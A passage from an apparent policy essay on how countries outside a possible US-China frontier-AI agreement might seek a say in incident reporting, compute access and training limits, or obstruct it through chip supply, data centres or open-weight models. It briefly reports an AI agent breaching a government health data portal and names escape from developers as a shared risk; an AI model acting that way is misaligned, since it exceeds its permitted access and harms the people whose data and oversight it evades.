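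The best reply is that an AI system that escaped its developers could do damage anywhere, so a country outside the agreement would benefit from rules that prevented this, even if it had no part in writing them. Singapore gave a similar reason for signing the September call. Wong said that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

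But this reason for the two powers to act doesn't show that they should decide alone. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Under the trigger Triolo describes, a similar breach would not require either power to warn the other, and Australia would not be part of the channel anyway. Outside states have good reason to want to take part in incident reporting at least, and including them would put little burden on the two powers.

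Giving outside states a seat in every decision would have much greater drawbacks, mainly delay. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express column by an Indian adviser on defence and technology, describes the UN's talks on cyberattacks. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary rules of conduct. The next round of talks failed, the General Assembly then split the work between two rival groups, and the rules are still not binding. The columnist concludes that the principal adversaries must take part and that consensus among many states is too slow for AI.

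These lessons seem to support starting with the United States and China, but the columnist wants the middle powers to build a system that "both giants can later join". The middle powers could do this for incident reporting and common tests, but not for limits on training, because few of them do the training that would be limited.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcing those laws need not wait for a treaty, but it would do little about a developer in a country whose government did not want to act.

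### Losing the economic benefits

According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a way of "freezing the capability gap". A column in The Indian Express recommends that India join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on "equitable access to compute and models".

China makes a similar case, although it is one of the two leaders. Its foreign ministry calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI "for good and for all", and wants the UN to have the central role in a fairer system (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The Indian Express column adds that China presents AI as a development right and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive. India has stayed out of the organisation because of mutual distrust.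 The Tribune's columnist thinks Beijing is content to sound responsible "while conceding nothing on capability". China could test that judgement by offering other countries a vote on something it cares about.

Other states' objections would depend largely on whether the same limit bound the United States and China. If those two kept a licence to train frontier models while everyone else gave it up, they would pull further ahead every year. If they stopped too, the gap would stop growing, and others could still train models up to the common limit. A ban that also covers the leaders is therefore less unequal than a licence. The NPT gives a few states a similar licence for nuclear weapons, and it has caused resentment for decades.

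A ban would still freeze the existing gap, which India objects to. It would also deny everyone the models that would have come next. A country short of doctors might have gained more from those models than a rich country, and its government may think the risk of catastrophe too speculative to justify the loss.

The two powers could partly answer this by promising specific amounts of computing power, which the NPT did not do for nuclear technology. One per cent of the world's stock in January 2026 would have been about 150,000 H100-equivalents, three times what the American Diffusion Rule would ordinarily have let a middle-group country buy over three years. Countries could use these chips to run existing models even while the agreement limited training, but inspectors would have to check that recipients did not pool them for a large training run.

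### Dependence on two suppliers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" when he announced support for the Canadian developer Cohere. His government is investing $1.6 billion in the company, according to Global News. Canada is an American ally, so the worry is not limited to poor or non-aligned countries.

Singapore's experience shows why outside states worry. It signed the September call, and two months later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore.

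Defenders of an agreement can reply that this dependence already exists. Without a treaty, the United States can change its export rules at any time. A treaty could at least require notice, reasons and a hearing before a supplier cut off a compliant member.

Countries outside the agreement now gain from the rivalry between the United States and China as AI suppliers, and an agreement might weaken it. A columnist in The Tribune thinks competition for markets gives countries such as India leverage. Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to a column in The Indian Express. A ban on training would end the supply of better models. Outsiders would then depend more on what the two governments agreed to share, and could less easily play one against the other.

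A fixed term is supposed to protect outsiders by giving them a regular chance to renegotiate, but how well it does so depends on what would happen if the agreement lapsed. The non-nuclear states could threaten to let the NPT expire because they would then have been free to build bombs. If a ban on frontier training expired, the United States and China would be the first to resume, since they have the chips and the engineers. A country far behind them would gain little from expiry, so its threat to vote against renewal would be weak. Under a licence, expiry would free the outsiders, so their threat would be stronger.

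### The American objection

The US government has the opposite objection. It already has a seat and does not want other countries to have a say over American companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September, according to the Indian Express column. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, so he may accept limits he negotiates himself.

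A small council in which the United States has a veto, as in the MIRI draft, would avoid most of what Washington objects to but confirm what India fears. Each seat with real power offered to outsiders makes the agreement harder for Washington to accept. As a compromise, outsiders could be allowed to block new duties as a group, as developing countries can under the Montreal Protocol, with no single outsider able to veto inspections. Even that would give foreign governments some control over American policy, and the current administration would probably refuse.

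### Which outsiders could obstruct an agreement

Most countries could do little to stop the United States and China from limiting their own companies, but they could undermine the limit by helping someone else exceed it.

The Netherlands has the most control over chip supply, through the chip-machine maker ASML. The MIRI draft would let China veto a sale of ASML's machines to Germany, and the Dutch government might reasonably refuse to join on those terms. If the Netherlands kept selling the machines, new factories could supply chips that the agreement did not count. This would take some years, which would give the United States and China time to negotiate. The Dutch government signed both the September call and the Paris Call, so it would probably prefer a say in the agreement to a dispute over it.

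The United States already wants to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China for its own reasons, and a bill introduced in Congress in April would limit them. An analyst told CNA that China would probably treat this as a "pretty big red line" and retaliate, which could end the talks before any outside state could obstruct them.

A country with large data centres could act much faster, because a developer could rent enough chips there to finish a large training run within months, and the host would only have to keep inspectors out. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both host large data centres, signed the call for verification, but Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil were not among the first signatories. These countries depend on American chips, so the United States could stop further deliveries. The new licensing rule also exempts American companies, so they will probably own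 more of the capacity, and they would have to obey Washington. The chips that local companies already have are harder to deal with, because stopping new sales doesn't remove them.

Companies that publish open-weight models could do the most lasting damage. Most of the leading publishers are Chinese, so an agreement that included China could bind them, unlike one among Western countries alone. France's Mistral would be the main publisher outside an agreement between the two powers. It is well behind the leaders now, but it could catch up while the agreement limited their training. If it then published its weights, every country would have them. Mistral signed the Paris Call, whose company signatories promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), but a company cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. France would therefore have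 to accept the limit on training, and it would have a strong claim to a seat in return.

India is less able to obstruct an agreement in these ways. It could still refuse to join, which would make it easier for other developing countries to refuse, and it knows from its nuclear exemption that a large country can stay out of a treaty and later obtain much of what members get. The Indian Express column suggests that India might join in return for access to computing power and models, a role for Indian evaluators in shaping the tests, and a place in any system for reporting incidents, because "harms originating elsewhere will land in Indian markets".
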